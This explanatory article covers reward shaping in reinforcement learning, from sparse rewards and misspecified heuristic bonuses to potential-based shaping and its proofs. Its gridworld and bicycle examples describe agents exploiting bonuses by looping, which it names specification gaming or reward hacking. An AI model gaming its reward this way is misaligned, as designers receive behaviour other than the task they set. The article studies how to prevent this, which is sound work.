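# Combining heuristic rewards with task rewards: when potential-based shaping fails and how bi-level objectives learn the blend

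## Rewards, policies and why designers add heuristics

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that maximize its reward. The reward is a number the designer assigns to what the agent does, and it is the only description of the task the agent receives. The simplest scheme gives a point for success and nothing otherwise, but success is often so rare that the agent has almost nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add rewards based on their guesses about how to succeed. Some of these speed up learning a great deal, but others train the agent to do something other than the task. Researchers have worked since the 1990s on how to add such rewards safely, and newer methods set the weight of each one automatically during training.

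*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) presented one method of this newer kind, called BARFI. One of the paper's test problems is small enough to introduce most of the field's basic ideas.

### A grid with a goal in the corner

The agent starts in the bottom left corner of a five-by-five grid, and the goal is the top right corner. It can move up, down, left or right, and a move into the edge leaves it where it was. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100 and ends the episode, which is one run from start to finish.

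This is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the squares), a set of actions (the four moves), a rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward for each state and action, and a rule for where episodes start. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state.

The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of the rewards in an episode with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much a reward loses for each step of delay. The expected return of a policy is

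$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r(S_t,A_t)\right],$$

where $S_t$ and $A_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. The shortest route across the grid takes eight moves, so the 100 comes seven steps after the first move. With $\gamma=0.9$ it is worth $100\times 0.9^7$, or about 48. A route of ten moves is worth about 39. Discounting is the only thing in this problem that makes a short route better than a long one.

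The state value $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the return the agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows $\pi$. The action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the return it can expect if it takes action $a$ in $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. On the square just left of the goal, under the best policy, moving right has an action value of 100. Bumping into the top edge wastes one step and has a value of 90. Moving left or down puts the agent two moves from the goal and has a value of 81. An agent that knew these four values for every square could take the action with the largest one and would need no further planning.

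### What a learner does with a reward

Q-learning tries to find those numbers. It keeps a table with one entry for each state and action, and after each step it moves one entry toward what the agent has just experienced. If the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, received reward $r$ and landed in $s'$, it forms a newer estimate $y$, made of the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, and mixes $y$ into the old entry:

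$$y=r+\gamma\max_{b}Q(s',b),\qquad Q_{\text{new}}(s,a)=(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\,y.$$

The step size $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the newer estimate. Suppose every entry in the table starts at zero and $\alpha=0.5$. The first arrival at the goal raises the entry for the final move from 0 to 50 and changes nothing else. On the next arrival by the same route, the entry for the second-to-last move rises to $0.5\times0.9\times50=22.5$. Value spreads back toward the start by about one square per success.

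The agent also needs to try actions that do not yet look good. It usually does this through $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration, choosing a random action with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise choosing the action with the highest entry.

Policy-gradient methods work on the policy directly. The policy $\pi_\theta$ has adjustable parameters $\theta$ (the weights of a neural network, for instance), and the method changes them so that actions followed by high returns become more probable. REINFORCE, the simplest of these methods, plays out an episode and computes

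$$\hat\Delta=\sum_{t=0}^{T}G_t\,\psi_t,\qquad G_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\dots+\gamma^{T-t}r_T,\qquad \psi_t=\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(A_t\mid S_t).$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\psi_t$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the action of step $t$ more likely in the state where the agent took it. $G_t$ is the return from step $t$ onward, and it sets how far to move. After a successful episode REINFORCE makes every action on the route more likely, useless detours included, and it relies on averaging over many episodes to sort the useful moves from the rest. (The exact gradient of the discounted return has an extra factor $\gamma^t$ in each term. Gupta and colleagues follow common practice and drop it.)

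That averaging is slow because the estimate is noisy. Suppose one action leads to a return of 100 and another to 102. REINFORCE pushes hard toward whichever action it happens to sample, and the small difference that matters shows up only after many samples. The standard remedy is a baseline, a number $b(S_t)$ that depends on the state but not on the action, which the method subtracts from the return. With a baseline of 101 the two actions get $-1$ and $+1$. The subtraction does not change the average update, because the probabilities of all actions in a state sum to 1 whatever the parameters are. The gradient of $\ln\pi$ is the gradient of $\pi$ divided by $\pi$, so the average of $\psi_t$ over the actions in a state $s$ is

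$$\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}=\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\nabla_\theta\,1=0,$$

and it stays zero when a baseline multiplies it.

The baseline changes the variance, meaning how widely the estimate scatters from one episode to the next. A baseline close to the typical return lowers the variance, and a badly chosen one can raise it.

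A critic is an estimate of state or action values that the agent learns alongside its policy. Actor-critic methods use the critic to evaluate each action without waiting for the episode to end, often by comparing $r+\gamma V(s')$ with $V(s)$.

### Why a rare reward is hard to learn from

A reward is sparse if it is zero for most states and actions, like the reward of 100 at the goal. A dense reward gives feedback at most steps.

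Suppose the untrained agent moves at random and has exactly eight moves per episode. Of the $4^8=65{,}536$ possible sequences of moves, 70 end at the goal, so the agent succeeds about once in 940 episodes. On a ten-by-ten grid, where the shortest route takes eighteen moves and the agent has exactly that many, it succeeds about once in 1.4 million episodes.

The learner learns nothing from all the other episodes, so its initial random policy stays the same however many of them it runs. Every reward in them is zero, so $G_t$ in the REINFORCE formula is zero at each step and the parameters don't change. A baseline does not help, since the typical return is also zero. In Q-learning, the new estimate is $0+\gamma\cdot0$, which equals the old entry, so the table stays full of zeros.

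This example is hard because of the tight limit on moves. With unlimited time, a random walk on an open grid eventually reaches the far corner, and the expected wait grows only a little faster than the number of squares. Many tasks are harder because one wrong action can undo or end the attempt. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) studies a simple case, a chain of states with two actions, one of which ends the episode. If success takes $N$ right choices in a row, a random agent needs $2^N$ episodes on average before it sees any reward, which is about a thousand for ten choices and about a million for twenty. Robot manipulation is somewhat similar. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an arm that must reach, grasp and place an object before it registers any success.

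One response is to improve exploration without changing the reward. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes this approach, arguing that $\varepsilon$-greedy with a small $\varepsilon$ is unlikely to find a long, specific path in reasonable time. The other is to change the rewards the agent receives along the way. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), a survey, says that adding a dense intermediate reward is common practice and mostly requires expert knowledge.

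### Primary and auxiliary rewards

The primary reward, $r_p$, defines the task, and the designer will judge the final policy by it. In the grid, it is the 100 for reaching the goal. An auxiliary reward, $r_{\text{aux}}$, encodes a guess about how to reach the goal. For example, Gupta and colleagues tried the negative squared distance to the goal. On the five-by-five grid, the agent then loses 32 for a step from the start and 1 for a step from a square beside the goal.

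The simplest way to use both rewards is the naive sum, which means training on $r_p+r_{\text{aux}}$ without checking what behavior it leads to. With the distance reward, the best policy under this sum still takes a shortest route, because every step is penalized and steps far from the goal are penalized most.

Another heuristic from the same experiments gives the agent a reward of 50 each time it enters the centre of the grid, a reasonable choice because the centre is on the way to the goal. But the agent can collect more reward by repeatedly stepping in and out of the centre than by going on to the goal. This auxiliary reward is misspecified because the best policy under $r_p+r_{\text{aux}}$ is not the best policy under $r_p$.

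The definition concerns the best policies, and an agent in training may be far from any of them. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, give an example where this gap matters. They compared three reward functions on one grid, with thirteen steps per episode, just enough to reach the goal without a detour. All three give a reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

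When the agent earns a reward only at the goal, $\varepsilon$-greedy needs on the order of $A^H$ samples, where $A$ is the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps. For four actions and thirteen steps, that is about 67 million. Their second version places breadcrumbs along the shortest path, one every $B$ steps, and each gives a small reward ($1/2H$) the first time the agent reaches it. The agent then never has to find more than $B$ correct moves by luck before earning a reward. In their bound on the number of episodes the agent spends on poor policies, this replaces a factor of $4(A/\varepsilon)^{H}$ with one of at most $4H^2(A/\varepsilon)^{B}$, so the exponent depends on the spacing of the breadcrumbs instead of the length of the whole route. With $\varepsilon=0.2$ and a breadcrumb every three steps, the factor drops from roughly $3\times10^{17}$ to about 5 million. These are theoretical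 bounds, not measured training times.

In the remaining version, the breadcrumbs lead away from the goal, into the bottom left corner. The learner quickly learns to follow them there and stay. To discover the goal, it would then have to deviate from this behavior by chance at almost every step of an episode, which again takes exponentially many episodes. Yet the breadcrumbs are so small that going to the goal is still the best policy under the summed reward. This reward is therefore not misspecified by the definition above, but it can leave the learner about as badly off as the goal-only reward did. A designer therefore has to consider both which policy is best under the sum and which policies the agent will pass through on the way to it.

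### Dense feedback that carries no direction

A reward can be dense yet carry almost no information about what to do. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a reward of $-1$ in every state except the goal. The agent gets feedback at each step, and the best policy under this reward is the right one, since the agent loses the fewest points by reaching the goal as quickly as possible. But if episodes end after 50 moves, every failed episode has a return of $-50$, whether the agent spent it one square from the goal or never left the start. A baseline that tracks the time remaining cancels these returns exactly, so the REINFORCE update is zero, as it was with the sparse reward.

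For Q-learning the example is less clear-cut. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) tested $\varepsilon$-greedy on a chain of states and varied how frequently the states before the goal gave a penalty of $-1$. When the penalty was rare, $\varepsilon$-greedy did very poorly. When every such state carried it, $\varepsilon$-greedy found the goal about as fast as a method designed for exploration. This is probably because of the Q-table's initial values. If they are zero, the value of each action the agent tries drops below zero, so untried actions look better and the agent keeps moving to new places. The penalty still gives no information about where the goal is, but combined with the initial values it records where the agent has been, which is nearly enough to find the goal on a chain.

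Because density is a poor measure of a reward's usefulness, Gupta and colleagues propose two other criteria. A reward is *instructive* if it is well aligned with the designer's goals. It is *instantaneous* if it is dense and also makes the best action in the agent's current state easy to identify. The centre bonus is not instructive. The constant $-1$ arguably is, but it is not instantaneous despite its density, because all four moves from a given square receive the same reward. The distance reward does better but is still imperfect, because it depends only on the square the agent is leaving, so the benefit of a good move appears one step later.

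Ideally, a heuristic reward would be close to the optimal action value. On the square to the left of the goal, it would be 100 for moving right, 90 for bumping into the edge and 81 for either of the other moves. The agent could then ignore future rewards by setting $\gamma$ to zero and still act correctly everywhere. But the designer would have to solve the task first to know these values.

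## How an added reward changes what is learned

An agent trained on the naive sum of the task and heuristic rewards receives only their total, so it searches for the policy that makes this total highest.

### Collecting the same bonus again and again

On the five-by-five grid the centre is four moves from the start and four from the goal. Take $\gamma=0.99$, the reward of 100 at the goal and a bonus of 50 for each entry to the centre. An agent that walks through the centre to the goal by a shortest route earns

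$$50\times0.99^3+100\times0.99^7\approx 48.5+93.2=141.7.$$

It can instead step out of the centre and back in forever, entering it every second step. Counted from the first entry, this is worth

$$50\,(1+\gamma^2+\gamma^4+\dots)=\frac{50}{1-\gamma^2}=\frac{50}{0.0199}\approx 2{,}513.$$

Discounted back to the start it is about 2,438, or seventeen times the value of finishing.

The agent is also likely to find the loop first. If it moves at random, it reaches the centre on its fourth move in 6 of 256 cases, or about one episode in 43, but it reaches the goal in eight moves in only about one episode in 940. It may therefore learn to stay near the centre long before it first reaches the goal.

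A time limit makes the loop less valuable, but with this bonus it never makes the goal the better choice. With 50 moves per episode, the agent can enter the centre 24 times, for a return of 933. If it leaves after the 22nd entry and reaches the goal on the last move, it gets 932.4. Even with eight moves, the tightest limit that still allows success, the loop returns 142.7 and going to the goal returns 141.7. The loop's three entries add up to 150 points, the same as one entry plus the goal, but the agent gets them slightly sooner.

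Lower the bonus to 40 and the limit does have an effect, though an awkward one. Two more entries are now worth less than the goal, so with 50 moves the best policy loops until four moves remain and then walks to the goal. It succeeds in every episode, at the last possible moment, and a designer who only counts successes will not notice anything wrong. (The agent has to observe how many moves remain. If it sees only its square, it cannot time its exit.)

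Giving the bonus only on the first entry removes the loop. The reward then depends on whether the agent has already visited the centre, so the state has to include that fact for the problem to remain a Markov decision process.

In the best-known real case, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle, then to ride it to a goal while balancing. The agent learned with Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning that updates toward the value of the action the agent actually takes next and passes part of each update back to earlier steps. The paper also used reward shaping, which means adding rewards to guide learning. When the agent was rewarded for progress toward the goal, it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly.

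The bicycle ends a loop where it started, so it can gain a net reward only if riding away from the goal loses less reward than riding toward it gains. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to added rewards that don't cancel out over a loop.

Researchers call such behaviour specification gaming or reward hacking. DeepMind attributes it to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. This fits the grid, where an algorithm that failed to find the loop would be a worse optimizer.

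### Rewards of the wrong size

Whether the loop beats the goal depends on the size of the bonus. An agent standing on the centre square can walk to the goal, which is worth $100\gamma^3$, or step out and in forever with a bonus of $b$ per entry, which is worth $b\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$. The loop is better when

$$b>100\,\gamma^2(1-\gamma^2).$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ the threshold is 1.95, so a bonus of 2 is misspecified, while with a bonus of 1.5 the best policy passes through the centre once and goes on to the goal. With $\gamma=0.9$ the threshold is about 15, because heavier discounting reduces the value of later repetitions. Both values of $\gamma$ are ordinary, and a designer relying on intuition is unlikely to guess that the safe bonus differs eightfold between them. The threshold never exceeds 25, so a bonus of 50 is too large at any discount factor.

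Penalties raise the same problem. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications that trained driving agents by reinforcement learning and studied ten of them in detail, mostly through correspondence with the researchers. For nine, they could compare the total undiscounted reward for driving well until crashing halfway to the destination with the total for staying parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the higher total to the drive that crashed.

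They then asked how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. This is the point where

$$G_{\text{parked}}=p\,G_{\text{success}}+(1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}},$$

with $G$ the total reward of each outcome and $p$ the share of drives that succeed. Suppose a successful one-kilometre drive earns 100, staying parked earns 0 and a crash costs 900. Then $p=0.9$, and driving is worthwhile with one crash for every nine successful trips, which is a crash every 9.5 kilometres. To move that point to one crash per 100,000 kilometres, the penalty would have to be about 10 million.

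All nine reward functions set a lower safety standard than the driving of drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the US. Even the strictest would have rewarded driving more than parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues roughly estimate these teenagers do. Real-world safety is not a fair standard for one of the nine, which came from a racing video game.

Designers have a reason to keep the crash penalty low. Early in training the agent crashes on almost every drive, so under a realistic penalty staying parked is its better choice. The best policy under that penalty is still the intended one, but a parked agent stops gathering the experience it needs to learn it. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Some older evidence supports added rewards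 that change with experience. In *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Laud and DeJong (2002) trained a simulated two-legged walker with no added reward, a fixed one and a changing one. They concluded that the changing one could greatly improve learning in the appropriate context.

### Advice that is right only in some states

Most heuristics are right most of the time, but rewarding an agent for following them can discourage the right action in the exceptions. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 driving publications clearly used shaping. The designers rewarded their agents for behaviour that is usually good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, keeping to one lane, passing other cars or steering straight. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the agent from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. In the racing game, the researchers reported that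 their cars missed the best line partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

Any part of a reward can conflict with another part. A penalty for fuel use, for example, also discourages hard acceleration, which is sometimes the way to avoid a collision. But as Knox and colleagues point out, the designer actually wants to save fuel. If the weights are right, giving up some of one real goal for more of another improves the overall result. By contrast, time spent in the middle of the lane has no value of its own, so an agent that gives up safety or speed for it gains nothing the designer wanted.

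A small gridworld called Hungry Thirsty shows how a change of layout can make a sound reward misspecified. Booth, Knox and colleagues used it in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) to study how people write rewards. Food is in one corner and water in another, with walls between some squares. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. The designer chooses four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

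One participant chose a reward of $-0.05$ for being both hungry and thirsty, $0.5$ for being only one of the two, and $1$ for being neither. When food and water are on adjacent corners, the best policy under this reward is the right one, but when they are as far apart as possible, the best policy is to stay hungry and keep drinking.

A rough estimate that ignores discounting shows why. An agent that stays at the water averages a reward of a little under 0.5 per step. If the food is three steps away, going back and forth between them averages about 0.65. At nine steps, the longest distance on the smaller of the study's two grids, the agent becomes thirsty and has to turn back on about 61 percent of trips, which lowers the average to about 0.4. The same participant said during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, because the agent would collect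 it at the water instead of looking for food.

### Rewards that suit one learning algorithm

A designer usually tests each candidate reward with one algorithm and keeps the reward that trains well. Booth and colleagues asked whether a reward chosen this way still works when the algorithm or its settings change.

They first ran Q-learning with 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, training ten agents on each, and ranked the rewards by the agents' true score over all of training. Then they changed one setting, ranked the rewards again, and compared the rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation ranged from 0.04 to 0.12 across three discount factors (0.99, 0.8 and 0.5) and was 0.11 between two step sizes, so a reward's rank at one setting barely predicted its rank at another.

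These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. An average over ten agents is noisy, and noise pulls correlations toward zero. Changing the discount factor can also change which policy is best under a reward, as it did with the centre bonus, so some of the reshuffling is due to misspecification, not the learner. But further runs confirmed the extreme cases. One reward that worked well with a discount factor of 0.8 and badly with 0.99 did so again over 1,000 new runs at each setting.

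The comparison between algorithms is cleaner. It used 107 hand-written rewards whose best policy was correct in the easy layouts. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning and three neural-network methods on each reward: DDQN, which is based on Q-learning, and the actor-critic methods A2C and PPO. The correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from $-0.08$ to $0.25$, with the highest between A2C and PPO. One reward gave a cumulative score of about 232,000 with DDQN and 107 with A2C, and the gap remained large when they repeated the test 30 times. For both A2C and PPO, the best of the 107 rewards was the task score with no heuristic added.

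If a team tunes a reward while developing a new algorithm and then runs older algorithms on the same reward, the comparison favours the new algorithm.

### How designers arrive at their rewards

Practitioners almost always design rewards by trial and error. Of the 24 whom Booth and colleagues surveyed, 92 percent had used it for their most recent reward. Researchers on eight of the driving papers told Knox and colleagues that they had used a weighted sum and adjusted it by hand until the agent drove acceptably. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely also used shaping, but none of those eight stated which part of the reward was the task and which part was guidance, so nobody can check whether the guidance changed the goal.

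Booth and colleagues watched the process directly by giving 30 people an hour each with Hungry Thirsty. The participants came from four American research universities. Most were doctoral students, and all had taken an in-depth course in reinforcement learning or used it in research. They chose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, trained at least three times, and submitted their best combination. The top ten received a $10 bonus. The first 12 people struggled on a six-by-six grid, so the other 18 used a four-by-four one.

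The researchers then computed the best policy under each submitted reward directly, so the quality of learning could not affect the outcome. In the easiest layouts, 25 of the 30 rewards led to the intended behaviour, but in the hardest only 14 did. The other 16 (53 percent) were misspecified, even though the people who wrote them had training in the field, the problem had a few dozen squares at most, and they knew exactly how the researchers would score the result.

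The session recordings suggest a cause. In 83 percent of them, the participant ranked the four conditions from best to worst and assigned each a matching reward. One participant chose 1 for fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for hungry and not thirsty, $-0.35$ for fed and thirsty, and $-1$ for both hungry and thirsty. These values are defensible as grades, but the agent adds up rewards over time, so the best policy under them is to drink water indefinitely. Only 30 percent of participants mentioned how rewards accumulate.

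Almost all participants (97 percent) added some guidance to the task reward, although every available algorithm could learn this task without it. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried another that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues count this as overfitting. The test is lenient, since the rejected reward had to do much better with only one of the three algorithms, but some of the gaps were large. One participant rejected a reward that scored about 138,000 with DDQN and submitted one that scored about 1,000.

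These findings come from one small gridworld and an hour's work by participants who were mostly students. An engineer with months to spend on a robot would test more and catch more mistakes. But the robot's task would usually be much harder to describe than staying fed, and there would often be no agreed score to test against.

### When adding by hand works

The naive sum is still worth trying. It takes one line of code and no extra training, and it can work very well with a good heuristic, as it did in Dann and colleagues' analysis when the breadcrumb rewards were on the path to the goal.

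Singh, Lewis and Barto found in 2009 that, in a version of the Hungry Thirsty task that never ends, the best-performing reward gave $-0.05$ for being hungry and thirsty and $-0.01$ for being hungry but not thirsty. Drinking therefore improves the agent's reward by 0.04 per step, which is enough to lead it to the water. But an agent that stays there still gets a negative reward at every step, so it has a reason to leave for the food, where it gets 0.5 or more.

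Designers also catch the worst mistakes through trial and error. Knox and colleagues found no blatant loops in the driving papers and thought this was probably because the designers had seen such behaviour in testing and adjusted the reward. They do not object to hand tuning as long as the designer tunes only the guidance and keeps the task reward separate and fixed. Booth and colleagues likewise recommend writing the reward twice, once to define the problem and once to help the algorithm learn.

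An added reward can speed up early learning while lowering the best result the agent can reach. This mistake can survive testing because the designer sees the learning curve rise faster than before and takes that for an improvement. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a 2022 paper on when one reward can safely stand in for another, found that natural-looking simplifications of a reward often leave room for reward hacking, and concluded that a substitute must meet demanding standards before it is safe to optimize.

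Gupta and colleagues say that any method for adding heuristics should make the agent learn faster than it would from the primary reward alone, while still producing the behaviour the designer intended.

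## What potential-based shaping guarantees

Potential-based shaping is a way of adding heuristic rewards that never changes which policy is best. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, as a guess at how promising the state is. On each move from $s$ to $s'$ the agent receives the primary reward plus

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

At each step, the agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and gives up the potential of the state it leaves. In 1999 Ng and colleagues proved that a policy is optimal with this shaping reward added exactly when it is optimal under the primary reward alone. The result holds for any potential function $\Phi$, however poor the guess, and the designer does not need to know the environment's transition probabilities. They also proved that no other kind of added reward preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

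### Why the added rewards cancel

Suppose an agent makes three moves, from $s_0$ through $s_1$ and $s_2$ to $s_3$. The discounted sum of its shaping rewards is

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)]+\gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)]+\gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)]=\gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The potential of $s_1$ appears with a plus sign when the agent arrives there and with a minus sign when it leaves, both times multiplied by $\gamma$. The two terms cancel, and so do the two for $s_2$. After $T$ moves, only $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. If the task never ends and the potential stays within fixed bounds, the first term shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, leaving a total of $-\Phi(s_0)$.

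This total depends only on where the agent started. It therefore adds the same constant to the return of every run from $s_0$, and so to the average return of every policy.

The same reasoning gives the action values. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is an average over runs that begin in $s$ with action $a$ and then follow $\pi$. Shaping lowers the return of each of those runs by $\Phi(s)$, so

$$Q^{\pi}_{\text{shaped}}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\Phi(s).$$

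Potential-based shaping subtracts the state's potential from the value of every action in that state, so the best action stays the best. On the square to the left of the goal, with $\gamma=0.9$, the four moves had values of 100, 90, 81 and 81 under the best policy. If that square has a potential of 60 and the goal has a potential of zero, the values become 40, 30, 21 and 21, and moving right still leads by 10.

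Because the equation holds for every policy, shaping also preserves near-optimal policies. If a policy's shaped return from some state is 3 points below the best possible shaped return, its primary return from that state is also 3 points below the best possible primary return. This is useful because training usually stops at a policy that is only close to optimal. Course notes from MIT (2022) take the extreme case of a task whose primary reward is zero everywhere. Every policy is then optimal, both before and after shaping, because the potential alone gives no policy an advantage.

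### The centre of the grid, with a potential

A bonus of 50 for each entry to the centre made looping there worth far more than reaching the goal. Potential-based shaping can instead give the centre a potential of 50 and every other square, including the goal, a potential of zero. With $\gamma=0.99$, entering the centre adds a reward of $0.99\times50=49.5$. Leaving one step later adds a reward of $-50$, which is worth $-49.5$ when discounted to the time of entry. The visit therefore adds zero to the return, whether the agent then goes on to the goal or turns back for another visit. A shortest route through the centre has a return of 93.2, the same as a shortest route along the edge.

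Staying in the centre, if the agent could, would not help either. The agent would lose $50-49.5=0.5$ at each step, and over an infinite wait these losses, discounted to the time of entry, would again total 49.5.

The $\gamma$ in the formula has to match the agent's discount factor. If a designer uses the plain difference $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ instead, entering the centre adds 50 and leaving subtracts 49.5 after discounting, so each visit yields a net gain of 0.5. In this grid the gain is too small to matter, since each extra loop delays the goal by two steps, which reduces the return by about 1.9. But with a potential above about 195 at the centre, looping would again be better than finishing.

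### Other added rewards can be safe in a particular task

A shaping reward without the potential form won't necessarily fail on a given task. In their abstract, Ng and colleagues write that any other transformation "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the decision process. (They exclude multiplying all rewards by a positive number, which is harmless.) Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) say that for any shaping reward without the potential form, there is some decision process in which it leads to a suboptimal policy. That process may be very different from the designer's task.

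In the five-by-five grid, the squared-distance penalty and a bonus of 1.5 for entering the centre (with $\gamma=0.99$) both keep a shortest route as the best policy, even though neither has the potential form. The same bonus becomes misspecified if $\gamma$ rises to 0.995. But potential-based shaping preserves the best policy when the discount factor changes, as long as the designer also updates it in the shaping formula.

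A designer who knows how the environment behaves has more freedom in choosing the added reward. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, points out that an added reward cannot change the best policy if its average is the same for every state and action. Suppose a gust of wind pushes the agent east or west with equal probability after each move. A reward of 1 for an eastward gust and $-1$ for a westward one averages zero whatever the agent does. If the agent could influence the wind, the same reward would favor actions that make eastward gusts more likely. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by characterizing every change to the reward that preserves the best policies in a given task.

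Shaping rewards can also depend on the agent's history. Bahrpeyma describes Generalized Reward Matching, a method for episodic tasks that adds a bonus to the reward and subtracts it later in the same episode, scaled up to offset the discounting. In episodes of exactly eight moves with $\gamma=0.99$, the method could add 50 on the fourth move and subtract $50/0.99^4$, or about 52, on the eighth. The amount subtracted depends on what happened four moves earlier, so it is not a difference between the potentials of two neighbouring states. The method is still safe if it offsets every bonus in full before the episode ends and never subtracts a bonus before adding it.

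### The potential at the end of an episode

The proof for endless tasks relied on $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinking to zero. A finite grid has a finite number of potentials, so they are always bounded, but most training runs consist of episodes that stop. If an episode stops after $N$ moves in state $s_N$, then, as Grześ showed,

$$\text{shaped return}=\text{primary return}+\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0).$$

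The agent has no control over $\Phi(s_0)$, but its actions influence $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ because they affect where the episode ends and how long it takes.

Grześ gave an example with two final states, both one move away. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent should choose the second state, but with shaping it compares $1000\gamma$ with $100+10\gamma$ and chooses the first whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.1.

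Even a single final state can cause problems if the routes to it differ in length. Suppose two corridors lead to the same exit and $\gamma=0.9$. The short corridor takes two moves and earns 10 on arrival, and the long one takes five moves and earns 16. The potential is 0 at the start and 20 at the exit. The potentials of the states in between cancel, so their values don't matter.

| Corridor | Primary return | Added by the exit's potential | Shaped return |
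|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short | $10\times0.9=9.0$ | $20\times0.9^2=16.2$ | 25.2 |
| Long | $16\times0.9^4=10.5$ | $20\times0.9^5=11.8$ | 22.3 |

The long corridor is better for the task, but shaping makes the short one look better because the agent collects the exit's potential sooner. Without discounting, both corridors would gain 20 and their ranking would stay the same. Giving every final state the same potential is therefore harmless in an undiscounted task, but not in a discounted one.

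These examples are consistent with the original theorem. In a discounted task that never ends, an agent that reaches the goal stays there, and a potential of $C$ at the goal gives it a shaping reward of $-(1-\gamma)C$ on every later step. The discounted sum of these rewards exactly cancels the leftover term. If the program ends the episode on arrival, the agent never receives them and the leftover term remains.

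The usual remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. Grześ had earlier suggested setting the whole shaping reward to zero on the last move, but he found that this leaves the second-to-last state's potential uncancelled. The potential is also set to zero when an episode runs out of time, so a square can keep its normal potential while the agent passes through it but have zero potential if the time limit stops the agent there.

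If the potential rises as the agent approaches the goal, setting it to zero at the goal puts a large penalty on the final step. This penalty cancels the shaping reward the agent collected on the way and leaves the task reward for reaching the goal, though it can look wrong to a designer.

A potential equal to minus the number of moves left to the goal avoids the penalty, since it is already zero at the goal. In the five-by-five grid, the start then has a potential of $-8$, so every episode gains a discounted total of 8 points from shaping. An agent that walks straight to the goal gets about 1 point per move. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a limit of 50 moves, an agent that spends the whole episode bumping into the edge at the start gets 0.08 per move and then 8 on the last one, which also comes to 8 after discounting. The guarantee depends on this final reward, even though it goes to an agent that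 failed, because without it that agent would get less shaping reward than one that succeeded.

### Potentials that change during training

A designer who cannot write a good potential by hand can have the program compute one during training, for instance from the agent's own estimates of state values. The potential then changes as the agent learns. Some researchers had argued that it must settle down before the agent's policy can. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is unnecessary if the program uses each state's potential as it stood when the agent visited that state. For the move from step $k$ to step $k+1$, the shaping reward is

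$$F_k=\gamma\,\Phi_{k+1}(s')-\Phi_k(s).$$

The agent gains $\gamma\Phi_{k+1}(s')$ when it enters $s'$ at step $k+1$ and loses $\Phi_{k+1}(s')$ when it leaves. After discounting, these terms cancel as before, and for a bounded potential the total is $-\Phi_0(s_0)$, the negative of the starting state's initial potential. Devlin and Kudenko also ran agents with random potentials that never converged, to demonstrate that the guarantee still holds.

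The pairing is easy to get wrong when the potential changes during a visit. Suppose the centre's potential is 50 when the agent arrives and the program raises it to 80 before the agent leaves. The program should still subtract 50 when the agent leaves. If it subtracts 80, the visit reduces the agent's discounted return by $0.99\times80-49.5=29.7$, and the agent learns to avoid the centre for no reason connected with the task.

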